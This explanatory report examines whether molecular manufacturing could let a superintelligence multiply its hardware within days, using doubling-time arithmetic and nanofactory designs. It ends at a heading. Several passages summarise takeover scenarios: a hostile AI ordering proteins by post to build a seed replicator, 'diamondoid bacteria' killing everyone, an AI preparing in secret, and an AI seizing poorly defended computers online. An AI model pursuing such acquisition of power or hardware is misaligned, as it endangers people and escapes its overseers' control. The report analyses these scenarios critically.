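# Molecular manufacturing as a route to rapid growth of a superintelligence's hardware

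## What molecular manufacturing is and why it enters arguments about superintelligence

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed method of building products by using molecule-sized machines to guide chemical reactions, so that a design specifies the position of every atom. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Nobody has built such a system. The idea enters arguments about artificial intelligence because the machinery, if it worked, could make more machinery of the same kind. In some scenarios, an AI far more capable than people uses it to multiply its own computers within days or weeks.

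Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this proposal in the 1980s, but scientists now apply it to almost any work at the scale of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, counts carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning microscopes as nanotechnology. None of these is molecular manufacturing, because none lets a user program the construction of large objects. News of progress in nanotechnology may therefore have little bearing on the claim about superintelligence.

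### From a gas molecule to a block of diamond

In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond forms there and, if all goes well, nowhere else. A chemist, by contrast, usually mixes molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and steers the outcome by choosing ingredients and conditions that favour the wanted reaction. On its page *What is a Nanofactory?*, the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the working cycle. A tool approaches the surface, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, reloads and returns. Most designs assume a very high vacuum, where few stray molecules can react with the exposed tool.

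A nanofactory is a proposed machine, anywhere from microscopic to desktop size or larger, in which a great many of these tools work in parallel. It needs instructions, electric power, cooling and feedstock, the chemicals it builds with. The best-known designs make diamond and other solids of similar stiffness. The Nanofactory Collaboration names natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main feedstock for these designs, with small amounts of other simple molecules to supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

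Drexler and the animator John Burch made a short film about manufacturing a plain block of diamond, which is about the simplest product one could ask for. The film is an animation of a design, not a record of an experiment. Captions in Nanotechnology Now's *John Burch*, an online gallery, describe the steps. Acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, arrives through a pipe. Rotating wheels purify the supply by taking acetylene molecules into small pockets on one side and expelling them on the other. Another wheel presents the molecules one at a time to bonding tools. The machinery strips off the hydrogen and adds the remaining pair of carbon atoms to a tiny cube of diamond on a moving chain. The cube grows pair by pair to its full size. Belts then carry the small cubes to machines that join them into larger ones, and a last set of machines lays the large blocks onto the surface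 of the product as it slowly emerges.

The design needs many tools because a single one would work far too slowly. At diamond's ordinary density, a cube one nanometre on each side holds about 176 carbon atoms (own arithmetic). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces an early description by Drexler of an arm that performs about a million operations per second. If each operation placed two carbon atoms, the number in one acetylene molecule, the arm would need some 2.8 billion years to finish a diamond cube one centimetre on each side (own arithmetic). *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, by the engineer Chris Phoenix, starts from the same difficulty. A single nanoscale fabricator cannot build products of everyday size, so Phoenix combines many small fabricators with a system for joining what they make.

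Engineers call that joining process convergent assembly. In the simple version that Freitas and Merkle work through, each stage joins eight cubes into one with twice the edge length. If the first cubes have one-nanometre edges, the edge after *N* stages is 2^*N* nanometres. Reaching a centimetre takes about 23 stages (own arithmetic), and a metre takes about 30.

In this scheme, the early stages handle enormous numbers of parts without holding up the late ones, because a machine half as large moves its parts half as far and finishes in half the time. Suppose the final module takes 100 seconds to assemble eight half-metre pieces. A half-metre module then takes 50 seconds to make each piece, so four of them deliver all eight in the same 100 seconds. Each step down the chain has four times as many modules, each working twice as fast. The four smaller modules together have the same frontal area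 as the one they feed and half the depth, so the whole stack for a one-metre product is only about four metres long. The 100-second figure assumes that a machine can handle a nanometre-sized block in a ten-millionth of a second.

### Cells, free-living replicators and factories

A replicator is any machine, or set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself from supplied inputs. The word covers living cells, imagined microbe-like robots, and factories that build factories. Many arguments about nanotechnology go wrong because people switch between these meanings.

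Living cells are molecular replicators. Their ribosomes (machines of protein and RNA) link amino acids into proteins in the order set by an RNA strand, and the proteins fold into enzymes, motors, struts and parts of new ribosomes. Drexler built the first chapter of his 1986 book on this example, which reappears in the anniversary edition, Drexler (2006), *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Cells show that molecular machines can make molecular machines under the control of stored instructions, but they are much weaker evidence that such machines could build diamond. The ribosome makes only one kind of chemical bond, as Freitas (1999) points out in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, and it works in water with flexible molecules. A diamond-building nanofactory would have to carry out several kinds of reaction with stiff, dry machinery, and biology offers no working example of that.

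A free-living microscopic replicator would be an artificial device that gathered materials and energy from the open environment and copied itself. It would need to carry the chemical machinery to break down whatever it found, a power supply, a full set of instructions and the tools to build with. In the imagined disaster called "grey goo", such devices outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. According to GiveWell, Drexler holds that grey goo could not arise by accident and that somebody would have to design it deliberately. GiveWell was highly uncertain whether anyone could do so.

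A self-copying nanofactory is different because it depends on supplied feedstock and power, and it stops growing if either is cut off. It also need not contain any part that copies itself. Freitas distinguishes "unit replication", where each device builds another like itself, from a factory model, where specialised devices together make every kind of device in the set, although none could reproduce alone. Similarly, a machine shop with enough different machines might make all of its own equipment, even though no lathe can make another lathe by itself.

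A replicator can be very small without being free-living. Freitas sketches a two-armed assembler that would fit in a cube 67 nanometres on a side and receive its power and instructions from outside. Adding an onboard computer would enlarge the cube to about 88 nanometres, but the device could still depend on prepared feedstock that is not found in the wild.

To get more computers, a superintelligence would need factories that copy themselves while their supplies last. It would not need machines that forage, so objections to grey goo do not refute the claim that molecular manufacturing could rapidly expand its hardware. That growth would still depend on the factories' surroundings, because twice as much machinery running at the same rate uses twice the feedstock and power and gives off twice the heat.

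### How Drexler's proposal changed

*Engines of Creation* (1986) relied on what Drexler called replicating assemblers, microscopic general-purpose devices that would build many kinds of product, including more assemblers. Drexler later said he had explained at the time that sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials. Popular culture adopted the idea of self-copying robots without that requirement.

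Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) instead described a desktop factory. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, the system weighs about a kilogram and takes in a solution of small organic molecules, which it sorts and orients. Mills, which are fixed mechanisms for repetitive operations, make standard blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Programmable arms then assemble the blocks into products around 20 centimetres in size. Each stage enlarges the parts by much more than a factor of two, so the system needs ten stages rather than the nearly thirty that doubling would require. The factory could also make another factory, in what Drexler put at roughly an hour, provided that it could make every component it contains. Drexler wants readers to keep the two books separate. The notes of a conversation with him that Open Philanthropy (2015) published treat the capabilities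 in *Engines of Creation* and those in *Nanosystems* as different subjects.

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argued, according to Drexler's summary in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), that molecular manufacturing can be done more simply and efficiently with systems that do not replicate themselves. In 2006 Drexler said, "There is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines."

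Drexler gave up the tiny device that copies itself but kept the factory that makes factories, so his proposal still allowed exponential growth. GiveWell records his argument that nanofactories could quickly produce additional nanofactories, and the word "exponential" in the 2004 title refers to this growth. In this literature, "non-self-replicating" should be read as describing the individual machines, since the number of factories can still double repeatedly.

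Whether any of it would work remains in dispute. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a cover story for Chemical & Engineering News, introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that mechanically pushing molecules together would mostly produce the wrong reactions. Drexler replied that precise positioning of well-chosen reactants would prevent them, and neither man persuaded the other. A committee of the US National Academies later examined whether manufacturing systems could build with molecular precision. According to GiveWell, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it declined to rely on them to predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of future systems, and it recommended experiments. That seems fair, since nobody can yet test the machines the calculations describe.

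Molecular manufacturing lacks basic evidence. The Nanofactory Collaboration still describes the nanofactory as a proposed system, and its initial practical goal is to demonstrate controlled diamond mechanosynthesis for the first time. A factory would repeat this single step trillions upon trillions of times. The Collaboration says the first comprehensive description of a possible experimental route to a working nanofactory appeared only in 2025.

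### Why hardware matters to a takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically all intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The closely related term "fast takeoff" means a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in days, weeks or months.

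Ord sets out a simple relation, common in recent models of the process, that shows where hardware comes in:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Here *L* is the amount of AI labour available for research, *C* is the computing power devoted to it, and *A* is how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers at once. If a better program halves the computing power each researcher needs, the same chips can run two million, and the company can install the program the same day. A second set of chips would also double the number, but somebody has to build the chips, the data centres and the power supply. Chan and colleagues concentrate on explosions driven by software alone because improved software can go back into research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically depends on years of manufacturing and construction.

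Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that while the generation time stays fixed, growth cannot head towards infinity at a finite date, however large the gain from each round. The same limit would apply to self-copying factories. If a stock of machinery *M*₀ doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to *M*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*), which is only exponential growth. But how quickly the stock grows depends on *T*. Ten doublings, which multiply the stock about a thousandfold, take twenty years if each doubling takes two years, and ten days if each takes a day (own arithmetic). Molecular manufacturing appears in fast-takeoff arguments because it might make *T* very small.

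A takeoff might begin without any new hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power of a single leading developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at roughly present running costs. Software progress could still slow down, because good ideas become harder to find and because testing them takes computing power, though Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on the second constraint mixed. The importance of nanofactories therefore depends partly on the disputed question of whether software gains alone could carry an AI all the way to superintelligence. If they could, nanofactories aren't needed to explain the rise, but if those gains would run out on a fixed stock of chips, rapid hardware growth is close to indispensable.

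Chan and colleagues mention highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing as a technology that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. In the nanofactory scenario, the technology also causes further growth. An AI becomes very capable on ordinary chips, designs a nanofactory, gets the first one built and only then multiplies its hardware. Chan and colleagues also caution that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. The AI would face these constraints until the first nanofactory runs, since it would have to work through existing laboratories and suppliers.

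## Putting the claim into a form that can be checked

The nanofactory scenario has no standard version. Since the 1980s, writers have disagreed about how long each stage takes and what the factories are for. In some accounts, the factories build computers, and the AI becomes more capable because it has more hardware. In others, they build weapons or other means of controlling people, which could take far less machinery.

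### The arithmetic of a replicator in a bottle

Many of these versions rely on the kind of calculation Drexler made in *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. Drexler allows about a million atoms for each robot arm and roughly 100 million for a simple onboard computer. The tape reader, chemical processors and other parts bring the total to less than 150 million atoms, and he assumes a billion to leave a margin. He bases the device's speed on fast enzymes, which can process almost a million molecules per second. At a million atoms per second, the device would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

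Drexler then imagines the device floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. In ten hours, or 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, a machine working alone would make 36 copies, but if every copy also makes copies, the bottle would hold over 68 billion. He writes that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day.

The multiplication is correct. If the atoms are carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the 68 billion replicators after ten hours weigh only 1.4 milligrams. They reach a tonne after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours (own arithmetic). But the result depends on two assumed numbers, the billion atoms and the million atoms per second, and on the bottle never running out of chemicals. Drexler knew the supply was limited. For a later design, which Freitas and Merkle also reproduce, he expected trillions of devices in little more than ten hours, after which either the special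 chemicals run out or somebody reprograms the devices to make something else.

Neither calculation involves an AI. Drexler was explaining how machines too small to see could make goods in bulk, and he counted time from when a working replicator was already in the bottle.

### More computers, or power over people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did much to connect nanotechnology with a sudden rise of AI. In most of his accounts, the factories are a means of gaining power. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in a mailing-list post that nanotechnology arriving all at once in finished form would let the winner take over the world "without much fuss". He doubted that it would arrive that way and expected it to start primitive. He associated primitive nanotechnology with destabilising competition and wars.

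Yudkowsky (2008) gave the scenario a timetable in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his version, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person orders custom-made proteins by post, and these assemble into a first primitive device. Yudkowsky suggests this would take about a week once the AI can solve the protein folding problem, though he says he imagined the whole story. The AI would then have what he calls "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale, and would not need robot armies or blackmail.

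His later work keeps this emphasis. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his example of how a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone involves microscopic machines called "diamondoid bacteria". He appears to have coined the phrase, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, is likewise about human extinction, and its thesis does not depend on any particular tonnage of computers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes nanofactories making weapons when an AI that has prepared in secret moves against people.

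These claims involve very little mass. A solid diamond cube one thousandth of a millimetre on each side, about the size of a bacterium, weighs 3.5 picograms (trillionths of a gram). One for each of eight billion people would weigh 28 milligrams in all, and a million for each person would weigh 28 kilograms (own arithmetic). A 1 kg factory would reach 28 kilograms in about five doublings, though nobody knows whether such machines could work or how many an attacker would need. GiveWell makes the same point about weapons in general, saying that atomically precise manufacturing would probably let people produce them at scale from an extremely small manufacturing base.

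The hardware version appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a book of blog posts, most of them from 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over whether one small group could outgrow the rest of the world. In the post *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky observes that a firm with better software must still buy its chips and electricity from other firms, so it cannot improve them itself. A molecular factory that could also make solar cells might supply its own needs and compound its gains independently of the world economy.

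Yudkowsky then supposes that nanocomputers already exist when somebody first runs a human mind as software. The copied minds might work at ten thousand times human speed and do about a year of thinking in 50 minutes. When a reader asked how much production this would require, he guessed roughly a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity. A cubic metre of solid diamond weighs about 3.5 tonnes, which is about 12 doublings from a kilogram (own arithmetic). In his 2008 chapter he makes a stronger claim, that a single desktop computer built with molecular nanotechnology could probably exceed the combined brainpower of humanity. If either guess is even roughly right, an AI could benefit enormously from new hardware long before it had a million tonnes of it.

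Yudkowsky also describes hardware growth that needs no nanofactories. In *Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 post from the same debate, an AI gets more computing power by renting machines or taking over badly defended ones on the internet. He writes that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. That increase is also about 12 doublings (own arithmetic), but it uses computers that already exist. Nanofactories matter to this argument only once the AI has used up what it can seize or rent.

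The boldest statements about industry tend to come without a timetable. Anissimov and Mijic, in a popular series for the magazine *GOOD*, propose self-replicating nanofactories as a way for a superintelligence to leapfrog human industry, and conclude that it is hard to put a limit on the speed. One participant in an online discussion of a takeoff forecast expected nanotechnology to lead from today's chip plants to dismantling the Moon, with no industrial development in between. A reader can't test either statement without numbers.

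A superintelligence might also gain power before its hardware grows much. In a 2021 exchange about takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, and the world to be transformed afterwards. On that account, slow hardware growth would not protect people, because they would have lost before most of it began. An objection can therefore succeed against the hardware claim without weakening the power claim. Confirming the power claim would not confirm the hardware claim either, since a few kilograms of dangerous machinery would not show that anyone could build a million tonnes of computers in a month.

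### Four terms to fill in

The hardware claim becomes checkable once it takes the form of a sum:

*t*(total) = *t*(design) + *t*(seed) + *n* × *T* + *t*(use)

The design time runs from the moment the AI is capable enough until it has plans that would work, including whatever experiments it can't replace by thought. The seed time is what it then takes to build the first working replicator, the seed, with laboratories and suppliers that already exist. *T* is the doubling time of the whole stock of machinery. The number of doublings, *n*, depends only on the starting and final masses:

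*n* = log₂(*M*(final) / *M*(seed))

The use time is the time needed to turn that machinery into something the AI can use, such as working computers with power, cooling and software. *Total Nano Domination* gives a good argument for counting it separately. Yudkowsky imagines a hundred groups racing to build replicators, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Replicators are not weapons, he points out, so to take over the world the winner would still have to design and engineer fusion bombs, surveillance devices or some other way to govern. He concludes that a week's lead might be nowhere near enough.

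The published numbers are for different terms and are easy to mix up. Drexler's 1,000 seconds is the fastest *T* that his device would allow. Yudkowsky's week covers design and seed together, but not industrial growth. In a published talk, the AI company Self-Aware Systems (2007) gave a much longer estimate for the same two terms. It said that whichever of AI and productive nanotechnology came first, the other would probably follow within a few years.

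Suppose growth takes 8 hours and use takes no time. If the design and seed stages take Yudkowsky's one week, the AI has its hardware after a little more than a week. If they take three years, it has its hardware after three years and 8 hours, and cutting the doubling time further would save less than 8 hours of that total.

Hanson's objection also concerns these early terms. In the discussion of his post *Whither Manufacturing?*, he pointed to the extreme intelligence that Yudkowsky's story requires. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know how to turn them into a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's industry combined. Yudkowsky assumes that the AI has this ability, so his scenario is not evidence that an AI would have it.

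Yudkowsky himself doubted that this kind of mathematics could predict a takeoff. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls would all bend the curve, and that self-improvement would amplify each bend. A reader replied that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions has no basis for saying that the process might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought the range of rates that would look gradual to people was similarly small.

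The reader's objection seems right about machinery. An argument that growth will be either very slow or very fast does not show which it will be for nanofactories. But the growth of machinery is easier to analyse than the growth of intelligence, because a kilogram of product needs at least a kilogram of material, and every factory needs power and a way to shed heat, no matter who designed it.

### From one kilogram to a billion

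The reference case starts with a 1 kg seed and ends with one billion kilograms, or a million tonnes, of machinery. As solid diamond, that would be a cube about 66 metres on each side. Thirty doublings multiply a stock by 1.07 billion, so *n* is 30. The table gives only the growth term and excludes design, building the seed and putting the product to use (own arithmetic).

| Doubling time | 1 kg to 1 tonne (10 doublings) | 1 kg to 1,000 tonnes (20 doublings) | 1 kg to 1 million tonnes (30 doublings) |
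|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 30 weeks, about 7 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |

The top row uses Drexler's figure from 1986, and the one-hour figure is roughly what he later gave for a desktop factory. At the slow end, *The industrial explosion*, an analysis of growth through self-replicating robots, tentatively estimates that the robots would take on the order of a year to double with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. At that rate, the reference case would take about a generation. Freitas and Merkle doubt that investors would wait even 2 to 20 years for a seed to grow, since the factory might be nearly obsolete by the time it was finished.

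Whether a given row counts as a fast takeoff depends partly on the definition. In Bostrom's categories, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a moderate one takes months or years. Thirty days of growth is too long for his fast category, though it fits the looser usage that includes weeks and months.

### Doubling in days is not finishing in days

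With a doubling time of two days, the reference case in the table needs 60 days of uninterrupted growth. So even if nanofactories could double in days, it would not follow that an AI could have its new hardware in days. To finish within a week, the stock would have to double every 5.6 hours, and to finish within a day, every 48 minutes (own arithmetic).

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gives a worked example in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*. His simple replicator copies itself in 10¹¹ steps, which take 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Hall's threshold for making products of everyday size is 10²⁰ deposition reactions per second. Each machine carries out 100 per second, so he needs 10¹⁸ machines. A single replicator would reach that number after 60 generations, or 69 days. Hall treated this as the simple case and thought that special-purpose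 mills could be ten times less complex than the robot arm.

Specialists can also understate the speed of growth. Freitas and Merkle write that replicators with a replication time of about 1,000 seconds could increase capacity a millionfold in 200,000 seconds, which they round to two and a half days. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each is 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours (own arithmetic). Unless they were allowing for long delays between copies, the published time is ten times too long.

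Growth of this kind also looks unimpressive until very late. With a doubling time of one day, the stock in the reference case weighs about a tonne on day 10 and a thousand tonnes on day 20. Day 20 is two-thirds of the way through, but the stock is then only a thousandth of the goal, so an observer who measured only tonnage might see little cause for alarm. Half of the final mass appears on the last day (own arithmetic). Demand for feedstock, power and cooling rises just as late and just as suddenly.

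### Why the seed's size matters less than the doubling time

Suppose the first replicator weighs a picogram instead of a kilogram. It would be a million billion times lighter, and about as heavy as 50 of Drexler's 1986 replicators. It would need about 50 extra doublings to reach a kilogram, so the reference case would take 80 doublings instead of 30. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, the total time rises from 8 hours to 22 hours. At one day per doubling, it rises from 30 days to 80 days (own arithmetic).

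An extra 50 days may well matter to anyone trying to respond. But this enormous change in the seed makes the growth term less than three times as long, while changing the doubling time from 1,000 seconds to a year makes it more than 30,000 times as long. The final mass has a similarly weak effect. Lowering the target from a million tonnes of machinery to a thousand removes ten doublings. It is therefore seldom worth much effort to argue over the size of the seed or the target unless the doubling time is already known to be long.

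A tiny seed may still be the better choice if it is much easier to build. An AI that could make a picogram device a year sooner than a kilogram factory would save time by starting with the device if the 50 extra doublings needed to reach a kilogram took less than a year. That requires a doubling time of less than about a week (own arithmetic).

### When the doubling time does not stay fixed

Multiplying *n* by a single *T* assumes that the millionth tonne is as easy to make as the first. In the one-day case, the factories weigh about a thousand tonnes on day 20 and can build roughly another thousand tonnes in a day. If feedstock deliveries cannot rise above that level, their total mass stops doubling and grows by a thousand tonnes a day. The remaining 999,000 tonnes then take 999 days, so the project lasts almost three years instead of 30 days (own arithmetic), even though the factories can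 still copy themselves as quickly as before when they have the material.

Missing parts can have the same effect. Yudkowsky points out in *Total Nano Domination* that self-replication comes in degrees. A system might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If 1% of the mass in the reference case came from outside suppliers, they would have to deliver ten thousand tonnes of components, most of it during the last few doublings (own arithmetic). The stock could then grow no faster than those suppliers could expand. Yudkowsky inferred from this that, with many countries at different stages of partial replication, there might never be a time when one had replicators and the others had nothing.

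## How long a nanofactory would take to copy itself

The totals for the reference case range from eight hours to thirty years, depending only on the doubling time. The doubling time depends first on the replication time, which is how long one fully supplied replicator needs to build a copy of itself. No such machine exists to measure, so engineers estimate its replication time by dividing the number of atoms in a design by the rate at which its tools place atoms. Other writers look at how quickly living things reproduce, because cells already build molecular machinery from simple chemicals.

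### Atoms divided by placements per second

The design method comes down to one formula, which underlies the analysis by Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*:

*g* = *s* / (*n* × *a*)

Here *g* is the replication time, *s* is the number of assembly operations needed to make one machine, *n* is the number of tools working in it, and *a* is the number of operations each tool performs per second.

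Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, uses this kind of calculation to estimate how fast hypothetical foraging nanorobots could consume the living world. He starts from Drexler's design for a molecular arm, which has 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply or controls. The arm's tip moves at one centimetre per second through arcs of ten nanometres, so it can make about a million placements per second. Freitas gives his replicator two such arms and a simple computer, and estimates that the whole device would need at least 70 million atoms.

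Placing seventy million atoms at two million per second takes 35 seconds (own arithmetic). Freitas gives a minimum of about 100 seconds, which leaves some time for movements that place no atom, although he does not itemise them.

Freitas also considers arms that move a hundred times faster, which might cut the copying time to one second, but he concludes that one second is "probably unachievable". Friction and other losses rise steeply with speed, so the machine would run much hotter, and heat makes small parts shake. He gives the example of a ten-nanometre sensor measuring a very small force. It gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin (about room temperature), 3% at 500 kelvin and 16% at 1,000 kelvin.

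The growth rate also depends slightly on how soon new parts start work. If a replicator starts building only once it is complete, the stock doubles once per replication time. If every part started work as soon as it was ready, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in that time and would double in 69% of it. A stock of one-hour machines would double in 42 minutes (own arithmetic). Freitas expects that designers will usually have replicators start building only once they are complete, because that is simpler.

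### Why similar machines get such different times

Hall's simple replicator has 10 million atoms, a seventh as many as the one Freitas describes, yet it takes 28 hours to copy itself because its arm works slowly. Hall gears the arm down so that each step is small compared with the other sources of error, and he allows 10,000 steps for each atom or group placed, including the time to discard and refresh the tool. At a million steps per second, the arm makes 100 placements per second instead of a million.

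One of Drexler's own designs uses a slow arm. Freitas and Merkle quote his description in *Nanosystems* of a small assembler whose actuators step ten million times per second but complete only about 200 operations per second. It would take about a day to build something as complex as itself. Freitas and Merkle add that Drexler does not explain how to separate the finished copy from its parent without disturbing the conditions inside the parent.

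According to Phoenix, Ralph Merkle's assembler needs 28 hours to place a billion atoms. It receives power and instructions as pressure pulses through the surrounding fluid, and the pulse rate limits its speed. Merkle calculated that the internal mechanisms could run ten times faster without that restriction. He later told Phoenix that a hundred times faster "should work if you're careful".

The table compares these designs. The operation count for Drexler's small assembler and the placement rates for the Merkle and Phoenix devices were calculated for this report from the published times.

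| Design | Operations per copy | Operations per second | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, two arms | 70 million | 2 million | 35 seconds, given as about 100 |
| Drexler's 1986 assembler | 1 billion | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Phoenix, one fabricator | 1.4 billion | 130,000 | 3 hours |
| Drexler's small assembler in *Nanosystems* | 17 million | 200 | about a day |
| Hall, one geared-down arm | 10 million | 100 | 28 hours |
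| Merkle's assembler | 1 billion | 10,000 | 28 hours |

The speeds differ by a factor of 20,000 and the operation counts by only 140 (own arithmetic), so the disagreement is mostly about how many atoms per second a machine can place. No one can settle it yet, because researchers are still trying to demonstrate controlled diamond mechanosynthesis for the first time.

### Adding arms and adding specialists

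Hall shows that a replicator with more arms would not copy itself sooner, because doubling the number of arms doubles the building speed but also roughly doubles the amount of machinery to build. Specialised machines do shorten the copying time, as long as they are simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm and have enough work to keep them busy.

Hall illustrates this with molecular mills, in which a conveyor carries workpieces past a row of fixed stations that each perform one operation. He puts the stations ten nanometres apart, allows a million atoms for each and runs the belt at ten metres per second. A mill that makes parts of 10,000 atoms would then produce a billion parts per second, so its output every millisecond would contain as many atoms as the mill itself. A complete system, with about a hundred kinds of mill and an equal amount of supporting structure, would copy itself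 in two milliseconds.

Hall deliberately chose an extreme case. One kilogram of such mills would take in 500 kilograms of feedstock every second (own arithmetic), so some other limit would apply before the speed of the mills did. Freitas and Merkle make a less extreme comparison between two systems of half a trillion atoms each. The one built from 50,000 general-purpose arms copies itself in 40 seconds, and the one built from mills is 40 times faster. For both figures, they still assume that an arm moves between tool store and workpiece in a millionth of a second and never waits for anything.

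Phoenix decided against mills for his own factory. Each station in a mill performs only one operation, and nobody had worked out how many stations it would take to make every part of a factory, including the parts of the mills. Changing one component could also require changing the mills that make it.

Hall points out that a slow first machine need not keep later growth slow. His arm, which copies itself in 28 hours, could multiply to 131,072 arms in 17 generations, and these could together build the first mill-based system, all within 21 and a half days. He then imagines a long series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last and twice as fast to replicate, and calculates that the entire series would take about a week and a half. As he says, somebody would need to have all of the designs ready almost at once. A superintelligence might manage that, but the calculation is not evidence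 that it could. It shows only that the doubling time could fall during the thirty doublings of the reference case.

### An hour or 1,000 seconds?

Published accounts differ on how long the desktop factory in *Nanosystems*, which combines mills with arms, would take to copy itself. Freitas wrote in 2000 that Drexler had calculated that such a system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle gave about an hour, because the one-kilogram system in the book's worked example produces about a kilogram per hour. Phoenix also takes one hour from the chapter with that example. The most cautious figure is in a list of the book's claimed capabilities, quoted by Open Philanthropy, which includes production systems that double the capital stock in less than 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

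One hour is the better figure because it follows from the stated mass and output of a particular design, and because Freitas himself co-wrote the later account. The 1,000-second figure is also the copying time of the microscopic assembler in *Engines of Creation*, which is a different machine.

Even the one-hour figure is a measure of throughput. A factory that produces a kilogram of blocks in an hour has copied itself only if those blocks include every pump, computer and wall in the original.

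### Phoenix's desktop factory

Phoenix worked out much of the layout that Drexler had described only in general terms. He assumed a working fabricator, a device that can make a cube about its own size, 200 nanometres on a side.

A production module holds 8,192 working fabricators, several thousand spares and a computer. Small cranes inside it join the 200-nanometre cubes into two blocks, each about three thousandths of a millimetre across. The factory's roughly 16 trillion modules sit in stacks on either side of tubes, which lead into larger tubes. Convergent assembly takes 19 steps to turn the cubes into the finished product, a diamond block 10.5 centimetres on a side. The block weighs about 4 kilograms, although its interior can hold machinery. The factory fits in a box 94 by 92 by 41 centimetres, weighs 9.4 kilograms without coolant and is mostly empty space.

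The factory draws about 200 kilowatts while working, as much as a hundred electric kettles, and all of it must leave as heat. Phoenix's design pumps nearly two litres of coolant per second through channels about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The coolant carries tiny capsules of ice that absorb the heat. He divides the factory into eight separately cooled slabs, because the pressure needed to push fluid through a channel rises with the square of its length.

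Phoenix expects the cranes to join blocks very quickly, so one production cycle lasts about as long as a fabricator takes to make one cube. He applies the tenfold speed-up to Merkle's 28 hours and gets about three hours. At that rate a cube of 1.4 billion atoms would take nearly four hours (own arithmetic), but Phoenix also expects a slight gain from driving each actuator separately. He calls the three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible". The hundredfold speed-up would shorten the cycle to about 15 minutes, which he thinks may be too aggressive.

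The factory takes longer to copy than a fabricator does. It could duplicate itself in one cycle if it consisted only of working fabricators, but it also contains spare fabricators, computers, cranes and walls, and it weighs more than twice as much as it produces per cycle. It therefore needs two or three cycles to make its own mass, and Phoenix adds another because some fabricators will fail while they work. He concludes that a duplicate takes three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours, and a factory of twice the size takes five or six cycles.

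He also estimates the time to get from a single fabricator to the desktop unit. Twelve doublings at two cycles each produce 4,096 fabricators, which make the first production module in another three cycles. Then 44 more doublings, at five cycles or more each, lead to the full factory. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, which Phoenix gives as about 40 days. That is the minimum fabrication time, and it assumes every design works the first time.

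With a replication time of 9 to 12 hours, the thirty doublings of the reference case take 11 to 15 days (own arithmetic).

### The equipment outside the box

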